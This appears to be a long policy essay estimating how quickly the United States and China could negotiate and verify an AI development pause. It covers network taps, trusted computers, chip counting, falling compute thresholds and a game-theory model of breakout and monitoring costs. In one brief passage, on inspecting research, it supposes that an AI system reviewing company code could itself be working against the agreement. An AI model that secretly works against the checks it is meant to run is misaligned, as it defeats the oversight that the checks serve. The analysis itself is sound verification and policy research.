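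The promised round of the AI dialogue was separate from the Shenzhen summit. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the governments had set it for 27 November, and no result is public so far. The leaders expect to meet again at the G20 summit of large economies, which is on 14 and 15 December according to WLRN's *The G20 summit is coming to Miami* (2026). The G20 itself may contribute little. *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* (Patrick, 2026) reported in July that the United States had cut back the agenda and saw the summit mainly as a setting for the two presidents to meet.

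All this is more progress than the two countries had made a year earlier, but lead time begins with a decision to negotiate, and neither government has announced a decision to negotiate limits on AI development. If they began in January 2027, an agreement would enter into force in November 2028 at the pace of New START, or in August 2033 at the pace of the INF Treaty.

### Could the United States and China reach a deal?

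Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, thinks an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Good evidence supports his view. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that Trump told the APEC leaders the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Bessent regards the American lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

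The Chinese government could reasonably ask why it should accept limits on AI while the US government is trying to keep China behind. The two governments also discuss AI through their trade officials, so a tariff dispute might interrupt the talks. Their trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

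Sceptics can also point to an earlier US–Chinese promise. In September 2015, after the United States threatened sanctions, Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would support hacking to steal trade secrets for commercial gain. They reached the agreement quickly but appointed nobody to check compliance. By late 2018, a senior official at the US National Security Agency was saying that China had gone well beyond what the agreement allowed.

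Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, objects that negotiating a global agreement takes years, during which the companies can carry on. He wants the European Union and the United States to enforce existing laws now, with prison sentences for executives or fines in the billions. The table of precedents supports him on the timing. But enforcement in Europe and America would not bind Chinese developers, and governments can prosecute companies while they negotiate.

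Supporters of negotiation can answer that rivals' hostility has often been a poor guide to what they would sign. In 1983 Ronald Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" and Soviet negotiators walked out of the missile talks. Four years later the two countries signed the INF Treaty, which abolished a class of missiles and let inspectors into both countries. An observer in late 1983 could reasonably have thought such a treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future. Reagan's reputation as an opponent of the Soviet Union probably helped him win over the Senate, and Trump might have a similar advantage.

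Some of the current evidence also favours them. LaRoche calls an AI hotline "a step in the right direction". The people 玉渊谭天 interviewed, including a former OpenAI engineer and participants in unofficial US–Chinese talks, were more hopeful about cooperation than they had been a few months earlier. In Shenzhen, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on preventing AI risks. Even Chan thinks that Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him more willing to allow discussions.

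The INF comparison has limits. Each side had thousands of other nuclear weapons in 1987, so neither risked defeat by giving up one class of missile. A country that stopped AI development might fear losing its whole position. The Soviet Union also had a new leader who wanted to cut military spending, while neither Trump nor Xi has shown a comparable wish to slow AI down.

Sceptics and supporters disagree mainly about whether small steps lead to larger ones. Supporters expect a hotline and shared testing methods to build trust and give officials practice in working together. Sceptics think that governments agree to these measures because they give up little by doing so, and may then use them as a substitute for limits. There are Cold War examples of both outcomes. The US-Soviet hotline agreement came two months before the Partial Test Ban Treaty, but nuclear arsenals grew for another 15 years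 after the Incidents at Sea Agreement.

Planners could next check whether the two governments have begun to discuss obligations. Gilad Abiri proposes that they discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. His opinion piece, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), appeared in Caixin, a Chinese business publication, three days before the planned November round. If each government required tests before release and let the other see how the tests worked, negotiators would have a text to build on. If the governments were still only exchanging views in late 2027, the sceptics' case would be much stronger, and planners would have reason to give more weight to the slow precedents and to the possibility of failure.

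## How long does it take to build the means of verification?

Inspectors could start counting the chips in a data centre as soon as they had access to it. Checking what those chips compute is much harder, because the owner will want to keep its models, its customers' data and perhaps its military work secret. Published estimates of the time needed to build equipment for such checks range from one year to five. Engineers can start before a treaty is agreed, so a government that paid for the work now could have it finished before the treaty entered into force.

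The shortest estimate comes from *AI 2040: Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's July 2026 scenario of a US–Chinese agreement to slow AI down. The technology in Plan A's Verification Supplement would take one to two years to prepare, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, whose author wrote some of Plan A and has recommended grants to organisations building such technology, so he is well informed but hardly neutral. Scher and Thiergart estimated in November 2024 that engineers could probably design and test one type of monitoring device in under two years and then attach it to existing chips. In July 2025, *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, concluded that states could not yet verify rules about what data centres compute. It said this could become possible within a few years, and its summary table assumes five years of serious effort.

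Much of the difference probably comes from how much information each proposal has to keep secret. As Kokotajlo explained to 80,000 Hours, companies under Plan A would publish what they do in the data centres where they train AI, and only the data centres that serve customers would stay private. Harack and colleagues deliberately made the problem harder by assuming that even intelligence agencies and armed forces might come under detailed rules, and that developers could train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency. Five years is therefore a reasonable estimate for a cautious planner, and one to two years for governments willing to be very open with each other.

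All of these figures are expert judgements about equipment that nobody had finished. They count years of serious effort, and that effort has barely begun. In spring 2026 about 40 people from companies, universities and think tanks met in Berkeley to discuss what to build. *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, an account by one of the participants, describes a tiny field that lacks talent and money. Demonstrations were still at an early stage about 17 months after Scher and Thiergart's report, so adding two years to the report's date would have been too optimistic.

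| Step | Status | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Declaring data centres | Exists | No estimate for AI; 30 to 45 days under two arms-control treaties |
| Counting chips and inspecting sites | Exists | Could start at once, given access (Scher and Thiergart) |
| Fitting monitoring devices to existing hardware | Needs development | 1–2 years (Plan A); under 2 years for one device (Scher and Thiergart); up to 5 years for a whole system (Harack and colleagues) |
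| Building checks into new chips | Partly exists, but has to wait for new chips to replace old ones | No overall estimate |
| Checking research staff and projects | Some methods exist, others need development | No estimate |

### Declaring data centres and counting chips

Each state would begin by declaring where its AI chips are, how many it has and who owns them. The Chemical Weapons Convention gave states 30 days after entry into force to declare their weapons and relevant factories. New START gave the United States and Russia 45 days to exchange data on their nuclear forces. Declarations that cover private industry can take much longer. The United States did not declare its commercial chemical plants until 2000, three years after the convention entered into force, because it first needed a law and regulations requiring companies to report.

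Most AI data centres also belong to companies, so a government that wants to declare them quickly needs a domestic register beforehand. Plan A includes one, and Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* explains that chip factories, chip buyers and the data centres that house the chips would all have to register with the government and accept inspections. A country could pass such a law years before it signed a treaty.

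The other side then has to judge whether the declaration is complete. Developers often house their compute in large clusters and data centres, as the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes, and satellites can photograph these sites without anyone's permission. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares images of two sites, in Memphis and the United Arab Emirates, with what companies had announced about them. The announcements did not always match the construction. However, satellite photographs don't show how many chips a building contains.

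Sales records can fill that gap, because only a few companies design AI chips and only a few factories make them. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States and China could trace 98.5% of existing chips by combining these records with a search for large data centres. A comment under *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* quotes the project's analysis that China might keep between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute out of the count without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The project is 80% confident in that range, but only if the US government does its part competently. The post's author acknowledges that team members had different intuitions and remain substantially uncertain.

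### Fitting monitoring devices to existing hardware

A count of chips shows how much a country could compute, but not whether a data centre is answering customers' questions or training a forbidden model.

The Berkeley participants mostly agreed on the outline of a system that could fill this gap. It uses separate devices that engineers can add to existing data centres, so neither side has to trust the other's chips. The owner first declares what its chips are doing. Small devices called network taps then record the data that pass through the cables. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the taps compute a hash of everything that enters or leaves. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data. An inspector can later pick some of the hashes and ask the owner for the original data. If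 the data don't match the hash, the inspector knows they aren't what passed through the cable.

The inspector still has to find out whether the data came from the declared work. To check this, a separate, closely guarded group of computers repeats the computation and compares the results. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a design that repeats the computation on several kinds of trusted computer, so that a hidden flaw in one would not decide the outcome. The guarded computers handle confidential material, so they must let almost no information out.

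Inspectors need far fewer computers than the data centre has, because they can check a random sample of its declared computations. If 1% of the declared computations were false, 300 random checks would find at least one of them with a probability of 1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 95%.

The taps are the easier part. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, estimates that taps between a data centre and the outside world would add less than 0.01% to its cost. The cables inside are harder to monitor, and inspectors would probably have to phase in taps there. Kokotajlo estimates that the first monitoring hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars, which is small for two governments whose companies spend hundreds of billions on data centres.

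Engineers have begun to test parts of such a system. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the engineering firm Amodo, describes a pilot on a single rack of chips. Under the plan, a red team of specialists would try to defeat the equipment. The team would have authority over the tests and would have to publish failures as well as successes.

Early tests also show why the work may take years. Inspectors might want to clear a rack's memory regularly so that no unapproved material can build up there, and they would want proof that it was clear. In a first test of a method meant to provide that proof, wiping one rack took about 24 hours, far too long for a working data centre, and apparently still left more than 100 terabytes unwiped. A different hardware arrangement might avoid the leftover memory and cut the time to under an hour, but engineers would have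 to build and test it.

A cruder device could be ready sooner. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting how much data can flow in and out of a group of, say, 128 chips. Chips that train a large model together usually have to exchange enormous updates, whereas the text of an answer to a customer is tiny. If the limit were ten megabytes a second, a one-terabyte update for a very large model would take about 28 hours to send, while text would flow almost as before. They think this needs only minor changes to existing technology and no access to the owner's code. However, engineers are working on training methods that exchange less data, so inspectors would have to keep reviewing the limit.

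The guarded computers may take longest to build. Harack and colleagues propose a data centre, verified by both sides, that can check confidential work without revealing it. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order". Each side would need to examine the chips, the software and the building closely enough to be sure that the other had not tampered with them. The most optimistic estimate for the taps is one year, and building this facility and agreeing that it was safe could easily take longer.

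### Building checks into new chips

Some AI chips can already prove that they are genuine. The talk *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* describes how processors and network chips can confirm to outsiders that they are, for example, real Nvidia products. Nvidia's chips also offer "confidential computing", which lets a chip run agreed code without showing either party the other's secrets. Scher and Thiergart warn that existing chips may not be secure enough to resist a well-resourced state, and an AI agreement would have to assume such an opponent.

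Servers in known places could also establish roughly where a chip is by sending it a message and timing the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within ten milliseconds shows that the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. The chip signs its reply with a secret key. If somebody extracted the key, the reply would prove nothing, so manufacturers would have to make the chips much harder to tamper with.

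Built-in checks would cover only chips made after the design was finished. Suppose the world's AI compute doubles every year, every new chip has the checks and nobody retires an old one. The old chips would make up half of all compute after one year, an eighth after three years and about 1.6% after six. So it would take roughly six years of production, after the years of design, for built-in checks to cover as much compute as the AI Futures Project hopes to trace with paperwork and inspections. An agreement meant for the late 2020s can't rely on built-in checks, but chip designers have plenty of time if forecasts for the 2040s are right and someone asks them to start.

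The device in Scher and Thiergart's two-year estimate is a compromise between the two approaches. It is a secure processor that works alongside an AI chip and can, for example, compare the contents of the chip's memory with what the owner has declared. A tamper-proof enclosure would destroy the chip if anyone interfered with it. Factories could build the processor into new products, and engineers could attach it to chips already in use.

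### Checking research staff and projects

An agreement that restricts research has to cover people as well as machines, because researchers can find better algorithms with very few chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that about half of the algorithmic innovations behind two well-known models needed less computing capacity than eight H100 chips. Nobody has a reliable way to locate every group of chips that small. But only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the frontier, and testing their ideas at scale takes many more chips.

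Scher lists 28 verification methods, and governments already use several of them in other fields. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, and auditors could work inside AI companies in the same way. The US financial regulator pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors can interview a factory's staff. Any member can also demand a short-notice inspection of a site in another member state, which has no right to refuse, though no country has used this power.

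Other methods are not ready. An AI system could read a company's code and report only the parts that break the rules, so human inspectors wouldn't have to see trade secrets. But inspectors would first need good evidence that the system couldn't be fooled, that it reviewed the code every time and that it wasn't itself working against the agreement. Scher also suggests research into lie detection, but notes that scientists have not established that polygraphs are reliable for screening staff.

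No one has published an estimate of how long it would take to set up these checks. Much of the work is legal and administrative, such as hiring auditors, protecting whistleblowers and defining which research is forbidden, so a determined government could probably do it within the time needed for ratification. The definition may be the hardest part, because inspectors can't check a rule until negotiators have decided what it prohibits, and Scher leaves that question open.

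Verification will also change as AI does more of the research. AI systems are easy to copy and harder to find than people, but monitoring them closely raises fewer legal objections than monitoring employees closely. Checks that suited human researchers in 2027 might need replacing by the time the agreement entered into force.

### What can start before an agreement

Governments do not need a treaty to begin most of this work. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) sorts ten methods by the access they require. Some, such as satellite imagery, can run now because they need little or no cooperation from the country under suspicion. Inspections of data centres, chip factories and developers need that country's consent, so they have to wait for an agreement. A third group needs rules about the chips themselves, which a country that makes or sells the chips can set without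 an agreement.

Development can also start now. American and Chinese engineers can each test taps in their own country's data centres, attack their own designs and work out how many inspectors they would need. But neither side can give the other a reason to trust the result by working alone. *All hands on deck* reports that mainland China has essentially no community working on AI verification for treaties. If Chinese specialists first saw the American equipment after the two countries signed an agreement, they would need time to take it apart and might reasonably ask for a different design. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. This would be a useful subject for the talks because it commits neither side to any limit.

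Nuclear test bans offer good precedents for starting early. The United States began Project Vela, a research programme on detecting nuclear tests, in 1959, while the test-ban talks in Geneva were making no progress. It launched the first Vela satellites in October 1963, a week after the Partial Test Ban Treaty entered into force. In 1976, an international group of scientists began work on sharing seismic data to detect underground tests, and it ran worldwide trials long before negotiations on a comprehensive ban began in 1994. The negotiators could draft rules for a monitoring network that scientists had already tried out.

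The gain in lead time depends on which work finishes last:

**lead time = the later of entry into force and the end of development + time to install the equipment**

The earlier worked example allowed two years for negotiation and one for ratification. Suppose that engineers also need one year to install the equipment once the agreement is in force. The table shows how long after the start of talks the checks would work. The first column of results uses the upper end of the Plan A estimate. The second uses four years, which with installation gives the five years in Harack and colleagues' table.

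| Development starts | Checks work if development takes 2 years | Checks work if development takes 4 years |
|---|---|---|
| When the agreement enters into force | After 6 years | After 8 years |
| At signature | After 5 years | After 7 years |
| When talks start | After 4 years | After 5 years |
| Two years before talks start | After 4 years | After 4 years |

Governments could double the lead time from four years to eight if they wait for a treaty before paying the engineers. If the deadline is the end of 2031, as in the earlier example, talks can start as late as the end of 2027 with a four-year lead time, but had to start by the end of 2023 with an eight-year one.

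Starting earlier still saves no more time in this example, because the equipment would be ready before the agreement was ratified, but it gives some protection if development takes longer than expected. Governments could reduce the total to less than four years by installing the equipment during ratification. If both countries required their own companies to fit the devices in the year after signature, checks could begin almost as soon as the agreement entered into force at the three-year mark.

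Spending early on verification can make sense even if a treaty is unlikely, because the equipment would cost little compared with the data centres, and the United States could also use it to enforce domestic rules or to check chips that its companies run abroad. The Berkeley participants disagreed about whether a working system would change politicians' minds. Some expected it to remove the main argument for racing, while others thought that governments currently want faster AI for its own sake. If the system were already built, politicians who changed their minds for any reason would not have to wait for it to be developed.

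### Starting with a crude regime

Early checks can be replaced later. Scher and Thiergart argue that inspectors' access can often substitute for technology. Inspectors without a working network tap can still count the chips, watch the doors and disconnect cables. They can also check with fair confidence that a hall of chips is switched off, which is much easier than finding out what a running chip computes.

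However, crude checks can only verify crude rules. A rule that certain chips must stay switched off is easy to check, but it stops useful work along with dangerous work. Allowing those chips to be used only to serve existing models would preserve most of the benefits, but checking this requires better equipment. Until that equipment is ready, a first agreement might have to be stricter than anyone would like or cover fewer data centres.

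The INF Treaty also operated before all its verification equipment was ready. American inspectors arrived at a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk in July 1988, a month after the treaty entered into force. The factory still made a permitted missile that looked much like a forbidden one, so the treaty allowed inspectors to use an X-ray scanner on missiles leaving the factory. The scanner wasn't working until early 1990. For more than a year and a half, inspectors relied mainly on measurements and visual inspection.

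In the worked example, an AI agreement enters into force at the end of 2030. Inspectors could confirm the declarations and seal unused chips in the first months of 2031, add limits on data flow where chips had to keep running, and replace those limits with taps by the end of the year. Checks inside new chips could follow later in the decade. Phasing in verification this way would protect governments if the point of no return came sooner than they expected. It would also let them relax the blunter rules in stages, which gives companies a reason to help with the better equipment.

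The agreement has to permit these changes. If every new device needed an amendment and a new ratification, the crude regime could last for years. Negotiators could let a technical body approve new equipment, much as the parties to the Montreal Protocol can tighten limits without ratifying it again. But the negotiators would need to agree from the start on who sits on that body, because changing the checks can change how much each side learns about the other.

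### Can anyone verify compliance at all?

David Sacks, an investor who became Trump's adviser on AI in 2025, objected in September 2026 that compliance with an AI agreement could not be verified. For now, he is largely right about agreements that regulate what data centres compute. Harack and colleagues agree, and say that intelligence services can learn only a limited amount about another country's computations from outside. The objection is much weaker against an agreement to declare, count or switch off chips, because inspectors already know how to check those things. To show that verification will remain impossible, Sacks would have to argue that the taps, limits and guarded computers will fail, and their designers can now answer that argument with tests.

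The dispute is partly about how good the checks have to be. In 1988 the American negotiator Paul Nitze told senators that verification was effective if the United States could detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the other side the benefit of the violation. By that standard, a few missing chips don't make an agreement worthless. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project calculates that a secret project with 1.5% of a country's compute would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. That calculation depends on uncertain assumptions about algorithms. If it is wrong by a factor of five, the time to respond becomes quite short, so a sceptic could accept the estimate for the chips and still doubt the agreement.

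The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that monitoring has to reveal enough to prove that a state is complying, but not so much that it endangers the state's security. Often no level of monitoring does both, so the states reach no agreement even if one would benefit them all. In one of their cases, Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War had reason to fear that UN inspections would help its enemies. In 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the inspections to listen in on Iraqi communications.

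AI data centres raise the same problem in several forms. An attacker could use a full list of sites to choose targets. An inspector might see model weights, military work or a research idea short enough to memorise. The monitoring equipment could give a foreign intelligence service a way into the building. The Berkeley participants spent much of their time on this last danger. Some of their designs conflict with the strictest security standards, which call for owners to encrypt the traffic that the taps are supposed to read.

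Harack and colleagues regard this trade-off as the central political challenge for some AI agreements, but they think technology can ease it. A hash reveals nothing useful about the data behind it, and a guarded computer can report "match" or "no match" without showing anyone the model. Cryptographers can prove that a computation followed the rules without disclosing its contents, although such proofs currently take around a million times as much computing as the work itself. Verification takes years to build because it needs these methods. If both countries were willing to show each other everything, inspectors could do much of the job with today's tools.

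Plan A instead gives up much of the secrecy. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* welcomes this because people could learn which research is dangerous and stop doing it. Openness would also shorten development, because the equipment would have fewer secrets to protect. But the leading country loses more from openness than the follower does, and the US government is tightening its controls to keep China behind. A planner who expects that attitude to last should use Harack and colleagues' five years rather than Plan A's one or two.

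Pilot results could narrow this range sooner than further argument. In the most informative test, Chinese specialists would try to extract secrets from an American-built device, and Americans would try the same with a Chinese one. If neither device leaked secrets, Coe and Vaynman's objection would be much weaker for data centres. If either did, negotiators would know they had to rely on cruder rules for longer.

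## How does growth in computing power shorten the time in which an agreement can work?

If governments wait for better verification equipment, the inspectors' job gets harder. Developers keep learning to get the same capability from less compute, so a treaty signed later has to set lower limits and cover smaller sites. If two countries sign a pause but keep installing chips, either of them could cheat faster each year, and the other would have less time to respond.

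### Limits have to fall while governments wait

Suppose training a dangerous model takes 16,000 H100 chips for three months. At 2025 prices those chips cost about $500 million, and inspectors could easily find the building that housed them. If better methods cut the compute needed by a factor of 1,000, the same training would need only 16 chips for three months. Scher and colleagues would allow groups of up to 16 chips outside monitored facilities.

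How soon this could happen depends on how quickly methods improve, and estimates of that rate differ by a factor of 20. The threefold yearly improvement mentioned earlier comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues of pretraining in models from 2012 to 2023. The uncertainty range for that estimate is roughly 1.8 to 5.3 times a year.

The highest estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher and colleagues work. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes the later stages of training. It fits a line through the models that used training compute most efficiently and finds that the compute needed to reach a given capability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. This could be too high if later developers tuned their models to the benchmarks. The estimate measures progress in catching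 up with what somebody has already built, so it is the right kind of rate for judging whether small groups could copy a forbidden model.

A rate of six times a year is a reasonable middle case, though nobody has measured it directly. It is roughly the geometric mean of the estimates of 3.5 and 10 that Cunningham and colleagues list for the whole training process.

The time until a thousandfold fall is ln(1,000) divided by the logarithm of the yearly rate.

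| Yearly fall in compute needed | Basis | Time to a tenfold fall | Time to a thousandfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | Ho and colleagues | 2.1 years | 6.3 years |
| 6 times | Middle case | 1.3 years | 3.9 years |
| 16 times | MIRI, low end | 10 months | 2.5 years |
| 60 times | MIRI, high end | 7 months | 1.7 years |

The fastest rates probably can't last. A 60-fold fall every year would compound to a 13-million-fold fall over four years. A planner can take these rates seriously for the next year or two but should be more sceptical after that.

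The limit of 16 H100 chips cannot be lowered much without covering home computers, and MIRI chose its thresholds to leave out most household and personal use. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft compares 16 H100s to a cluster at a well-funded university laboratory and estimates that one H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most home computers. A limit ten times lower would cover a set of about five to 16 home computers, and a limit a hundred times lower would cover many single machines.

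The limits on training runs have the same problem. An H100 can do about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, and training might use half of that capacity, so sixteen of them would need about four years to reach 10<sup>24</sup> operations, where the draft's ban on training begins. The two limits work together today because nobody could practically carry out a banned run on an unmonitored cluster.

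Suppose governments take four years to get the agreement working, as in the earlier example. Even at the slowest rate in the table, the compute needed falls 81-fold in that time. To ban the same capabilities, negotiators would have to lower the limit to about 1.2 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations. Just 16 chips could complete a run of that size in about 18 days. Negotiators would therefore have to lower the limit on unmonitored chips too, and inspectors would have to visit many more places.

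MIRI's draft would have a technical body update the thresholds, and its director-general could change key ones in an emergency for up to 30 days before the United States and China had to approve. The draft would also restrict research into training methods that need much less compute, more efficient chips and training spread across many sites, which should slow the rate at which the thresholds go out of date. But none of this applies until the agreement is in force. Until then, researchers will go on publishing better methods, and a later treaty can't remove those from public knowledge.

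The problem could be smaller than these calculations suggest, for two reasons. First, some improvements work only at large scale, so a method that saves a big developer 90% of its compute may do little for someone with 16 chips. Second, Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that anyone who thinks a small hidden cluster could reach superintelligence in two years should expect the main projects, with far more compute, to get there in a few months. If AI progress depends heavily on compute, it is slower and easier to govern.

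Kokotajlo's argument is more reassuring about Plan A than about MIRI's draft. For the first several years of Plan A, the main projects keep advancing in the open, so a hidden project has to progress faster than they do to get ahead. Under a complete halt like the one in MIRI's draft, a hidden project could get ahead even if it progressed slowly.

### Why a paused leader stays ahead for a while

Gan's November 2026 preprint models the period after an agreement is signed. Two countries, a leader and a follower, stop making their AI more capable but continue safety research. Each worries about a breakout, in which the other secretly advances its AI in breach of the agreement. The response window is the time a country has to detect a breakout and respond before it succeeds.

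As mentioned earlier, the follower starts six months behind but needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped, because ideas borrowed from the leader help less as the gap closes. A simplified case with constant research speed shows how this doubles the time. Call the initial gap 100 points. At first the follower gains about 13 points a month from borrowed ideas and 3.4 from its own research. At that pace it would close the gap in six months, which is what a six-month lead means. But when 50 points remain, borrowed ideas bring only about 6.6 points a month, and near the end the follower depends almost entirely on its own work. The formula is:

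**catch-up time = ln(1 + u) ÷ δ**

Here δ is the share of the remaining gap that borrowed ideas close each month, and u is the initial ratio of borrowed progress to the follower's own. In this case δ is about 13% and u is about 3.9, and the result is 12 months.

Nobody has measured how much of the follower's progress comes from borrowed ideas. Gan estimated the share by working backwards from the AI Futures Project's judgement of the lead and the catch-up time. With a catch-up time of 12 months, a four-month lead would mean that the follower borrows 94% of its progress, and an eight-month lead would mean 58%.

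During the pause, the gap stays the same, but compute doubles every six months. In the model, quadrupling the compute doubles the pace of research. A follower that starts cheating after a year therefore does its own research twice as fast as one that cheats on the first day, and it catches up in 8.6 months instead of 12. If it starts cheating after two years, it catches up in 5.7 months.

An outside observer would see no change, because neither country's declared models have improved. But a rule that inspectors must find any breach within ten months, though adequate at the start, would be too slow a year later, because the follower could then overtake the leader in under ten months.

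### When monitoring costs more than it is worth

To work out how long both countries would keep such an agreement, Gan gives each possible outcome a payoff.

| What happens | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Both countries pause | 2.5 each |
| Both race | 1.0 each |
| One advances secretly and the other does not respond in time | 3.2 for the one that advances, 0.6 for the one that waits |

The payoffs come from assumed values. Survival is worth 1 to each country. Full strategic control is worth 4, and the two countries share it equally if both pause or both race. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both race. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. So a mutual pause is worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 to each country, and a race is worth 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0. A successful breakout is worth 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2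 to the country that advances, and the country that waited gets 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6.

Without monitoring, the two countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by advancing, whatever the other does, so both race and end up with a payoff of 1.0 instead of 2.5.

Monitoring can remove the incentive to cheat. If a country discovers a breakout in time, it restarts its own programme, because racing is worth 1.0 and waiting only 0.6. The cheating country then gets 1.0 instead of 3.2. If p is the chance of discovery in time, cheating is worth 3.2 − 2.2p on average. Complying is worth 2.5, so cheating is no longer the better choice once p reaches 0.7 ÷ 2.2, or about 32%.

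A shorter response window requires more monitoring to keep a 32% chance of discovering a breach in time. If monitoring would discover a continuing breach at a rate of m discoveries per month, and the window is w months, the chance of at least one discovery in time is 1 − e<sup>−mw</sup>. This reaches 32% when m × w = 0.383, so halving the window doubles the discovery rate needed.

Each country also has to think that the monitoring is worth its price. In the example it costs each of them 27 × m, and each gains 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5 from pausing instead of racing. So neither will pay for more than m = 1.5 ÷ 27, or 0.0556. At that rate, the shortest window in which monitoring can still deter a breakout is:

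**0.383 ÷ 0.0556 ≈ 6.89 months**

The follower's catch-up time falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9 of the pause. After that, the burdens of monitoring strong enough to deter cheating would outweigh the agreement's benefits.

| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Average time to discovery needed | Payoff after monitoring costs | Better than racing (1.0)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 31 months | 1.64 | Yes |
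| 6 | 10.25 | 27 months | 1.49 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 22 months | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 19 months | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 15 months | 0.70 | No |

The average time to discovery can be longer than the response window because a 32% chance of discovery within that window is enough to make cheating unattractive. Other countries would still be at risk, because a government that cheated anyway, perhaps because its leaders judged the payoffs differently, would succeed 68% of the time.

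A planner who tolerates a 10% chance of a successful breakout would need the monitoring level, m, to be 0.19 at the start of the pause. That much monitoring would cost each country 5.2, more than three times what it gains from the agreement. The cost of monitoring would have to fall by about 70% before meeting this standard was worthwhile for the countries, even for the first month.

### What moves the date

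The date of month 18.9 depends far more on some inputs than on others. The table shows how the date shifts when only one input is changed at a time.

| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| A country needs two months to respond after a discovery | 10.9 |
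| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader but is still six months behind | Never holds |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Takeoff at full speed would last 36 months instead of 18 | 19.1 |

At half the cost, the agreement holds until month 31.8 of a planned 36-month pause. By then the pause is so close to ending that the leader would restart on schedule before a cheater could catch up. At double the cost, the agreement would not work even on the first day, because the shortest workable window is 13.8 months and only 12 are available. Whether such an agreement is possible could therefore depend on the verification research described earlier.

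Slow responses directly shorten the time in which an agreement can work. If governments took two months to confirm a discovery, argue about it and restart their programmes, the agreement would hold for eight months less. Gan assumes no such delay in the main example, which is optimistic about how quickly governments would respond.

A follower with as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months, because it relies on its own research and doesn't slow down as the gap closes. Halving the cost of monitoring would also help here. The shortest workable window would then be about 3.4 months, so an agreement could start, but by the same equations the agreement would hold for only about five months.

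Estimates for real countries are less encouraging than the main example, in which the follower's own research is only as fast as 1.7% of the leader's compute would allow. Tom Davidson's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, published by Forethought, gives figures from Plan A in which the United States would have 80% of the world's AI compute before a deal and China 8%, a tenth as much. If China used its chips equally well and was still six months behind, the model's last date would fall between month 2.5 and month 8.

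If two countries had equally capable AI, any secret advance would immediately put the country that cheated ahead, so the agreement could hold only if a small lead was not decisive. If a country needed a 12-month lead to dominate the other, the agreement would hold until month 12.4, but if six months was enough, the agreement would never hold.

The agreement also ends sooner, at month 10.8, if the leader expects to win 55% of the control in a race instead of half, because the follower then has less to lose by cheating. If the follower expects 55%, the agreement lasts until month 25.7. The leader's negotiators might therefore make an agreement last longer by giving the follower a larger share of the benefits.

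The safety research helps by making the pause itself more attractive. In Gan's simulations, a 36-month pause is about a third less dangerous if the follower does as much safety research as the leader. In the game, this reduction lowers the risk under a mutual pause from 10% to 6.8% and raises the pause's payoff from 2.5 to 2.6. Each country then has slightly more to lose by cheating and will pay more for monitoring, so a window of 5.4 months is enough. The gain would remain even if checking the safety research made monitoring up to 27% more expensive.

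### An agreement that can also come too early

The risks in the game are milder than those in Gan's own simulations, where the chance of catastrophe is 80% if both countries race and 2.3% if both keep to a 36-month pause. If the game uses those figures instead, there is an earliest date at which an agreement can work as well as a latest one.

This happens because the leader's threat to restart stops being believable. A leader that discovered a breakout on the first day would have to choose between waiting, which leaves the follower in control, and joining a race that would probably end in disaster. Waiting is the better choice, and the follower knows this, so no amount of monitoring deters the follower.

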